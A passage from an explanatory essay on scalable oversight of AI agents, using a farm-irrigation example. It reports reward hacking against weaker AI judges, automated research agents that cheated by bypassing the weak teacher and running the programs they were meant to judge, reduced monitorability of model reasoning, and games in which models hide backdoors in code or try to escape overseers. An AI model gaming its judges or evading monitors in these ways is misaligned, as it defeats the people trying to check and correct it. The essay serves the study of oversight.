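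The improvement from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than tossing a coin. The AI judges started with more knowledge and had less room to improve. When not told to adopt a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Most other AI judges showed no gain comparable to that of the human judges.

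Groups of people improved from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers weighted their votes. Adding more AI judges to a group did not significantly improve its results, as one might expect if the judges' errors are correlated. When similar AI judges discussed the question, a minority with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. A panel of AI overseers may therefore work better if their verdicts are collected separately.

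The debaters in these experiments had not been trained against the judge. If training rewards whatever the judge accepts, a system will produce more of the wrong answers that the judge mistakes for right ones. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without the system planning to outwit the judge.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used mathematics problems to study whether a weaker system can oversee a stronger one at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a Gemini model against a weaker judge that stayed the same throughout. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy began to fall. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that argued against each solution. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, its author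 received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

Debate kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the true answers. The gain at the peak is small, but keeping the judge reliable for longer matters more, because a builder who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

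The result depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early trials without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Limits of up to 150 words fixed the problem, but they prevented the critic from explaining complicated faults. A critic of the farm's pumping plan might need more than 150 words to explain how clay compacts.

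### Training a strong model on a weak one's labels

A builder could also make the overseer stronger and use weaker but trusted judges as its teachers. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in 2023 under the name "weak-to-strong generalization". *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure. Researchers train a small model on correct labels, use it to label new examples, and train a larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. They then train another copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. The standard measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

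```
PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak model)
      / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)
```

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the larger one is right 75% of the time when trained on the small model's labels and 80% when trained on correct ones. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75. The larger model outperforms the small one, presumably because its earlier training let it learn the intended task from the labels without copying every error.

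In the farm example, the labels might come from a water inspector who has judged many pumping requests. A strong model could learn to ignore her occasional mistakes. But if she always overlooked the effects on distant wells, the model might reasonably conclude that those effects had no bearing on what she meant by "lawful".

The method can also fail when conditions change. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested it on image recognition with 19 kinds of image corruption. For 11 of them, the stronger model performed worse than its weak teacher. An overseer that learned from decisions made in wet years could have similar trouble in a drought.

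In 2026, AI agents greatly improved the method on one test. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods for predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The agents could check their test score as often as they liked, so the best result probably came partly from repeated attempts.

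According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, they found no statistically significant improvement.

The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the teacher. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge to see which ones worked. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. They could do this partly because the task had known answers. Anyone using agents to improve a real overseer would have to detect such shortcuts in cases where nobody knows the right verdict.

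### Making the agent justify itself

If producing an answer takes more ability than checking it, the stronger system can do some of the checker's work. The overseer could require the irrigation agent to list every well, attach the meter readings, cite the law it relies on and explain its forecast step by step before increasing the pumping. It would refuse any plan whose justification it couldn't follow. For a numerical cap, the justification could be a proof that a solver checks.

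Models can also learn to write justifications that weaker models can follow. Elasky and colleagues describe earlier work on "prover-verifier games", in which a model practises producing solutions that a small verifier can evaluate. The games reward reasoning that is easy to follow, which they note is not the same as a true conclusion, so a clear argument can still rest on a false reading.

Requiring the agent to make specific statements helps the overseer catch omissions. If the agent must declare that it has listed all the farm's wells, the overseer can compare the list with the water authority's records. This works only for facts that somebody thought to ask about. The agent could still leave out an informal promise to a neighbour if the required statements don't cover promises.

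An overseer might also read the reasoning an agent writes for itself before it acts, but this is less dependable if the reasoning no longer reveals what the agent is doing. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability, meaning misbehaviour had become harder to detect by observing a model.

### How success changes with the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much weaker an overseer can be. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". They rated each model's skill in both roles using Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. The Guard's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two ratings:

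```
chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini − Guard) / 400))
```

With equal ratings, the chance is 50%. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, it is about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game, which may rise faster or slower than general ability. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model can play at all, then rise with general ability, and level off once better play is no longer possible. Skill at noughts and crosses levels off early, since two perfect players always draw.

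The table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the system to be overseen is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Whose skill rises faster with general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one secret killer among the players | Overseer's | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer's | 51.7% |
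| Backdoor Code | Detect a fault that another model has hidden in a program | Attacker's | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping | Overseer's | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but its estimated success rate is barely better than chance, since a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

The estimates assume that people may use a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Each step is easier because the gap is smaller, but every step has to succeed. Whether a chain helps depends on how much the game favours the overseer. In the invented example below, the final system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer, and skill in both roles rises by one point for each point of general ability.

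| Steps in the chain | Overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | Neither side has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

A chain of two steps helps a little when the task favours the overseer, but otherwise each extra step makes failure more likely. A builder should therefore first try to give the overseer an advantage, perhaps by requiring justifications or reading the meter directly.

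The results count against the strict parity claim, that an overseer must be as capable as the system it oversees. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers won little more than half their games against the weakest overseers. More capable attackers won more often mainly because their altered programs worked more often, and they were no better at hiding the fault. The 10% estimate for this game is much more pessimistic because it assumes that attackers' skill keeps rising on the same trend.

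That assumption is one of several reasons not to take the percentages literally. The researchers estimated the results of chains from single games, without running a chain. They also told the models to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive through training might behave differently. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The more useful finding is that the effect of an ability gap varies widely between tasks, so a builder can't use an overseer's skill at finding faulty code to predict how well it will judge pumping plans.

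AI companies already use models to monitor agents, but these more elaborate scalable oversight protocols are still mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### Designs that try to avoid the contest

Some researchers want an overseer that doesn't have to outthink the agent. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a design with three parts. A world model predicts how actions affect the surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that a plan meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a probability, such as a 99.9% chance that no neighbouring well runs dry within twenty years. The agent can be far more capable than the verifier, because the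 verifier only has to check the proof that the agent finds. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme to develop the idea.

A stronger agent may still get past a weaker overseer through errors in the world model. If it searches thousands of plans for one with a valid proof of safety, it may find one that looks safe only because the model is wrong. For example, if the model wrongly assumes that drained clay refills, the agent could prove that heavy groundwater pumping does no lasting damage. Even a better verifier would accept that proof, because it is valid under the model.

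Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different design, "Scientist AI", in 2025. It would have no goals of its own. It would form theories to explain its observations and answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty about those theories. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance were too high. Etzioni and Etzioni assumed that guardians would have no motives or interests of their own, whereas Bengio treats this as something researchers have to achieve. He founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to work on it.

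Bengio has said that such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, which is something close to the parity claim. His Scientist AI design therefore uses a very capable overseer and aims to make it safe by removing its reasons to deceive anyone. Critics may doubt that it will stay safe, since a system rewarded for useful predictions might learn to influence what it predicts. Both designs were still research projects in 2026.

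Both designs still depend on deciding what counts as harm. Dalrymple's verifier needs a specification to check against, and Bengio's guardrail needs a question to answer. Builders could ask Scientist AI for the chance that the pumping will "harm the neighbours", but interpreting "harm" raises the same difficulties as interpreting "reasonable use". They could instead ask for the chance that a certain well will fall by more than two metres. That question is much clearer, but someone has to decide that two metres is too much and remember to ask about the other wells.
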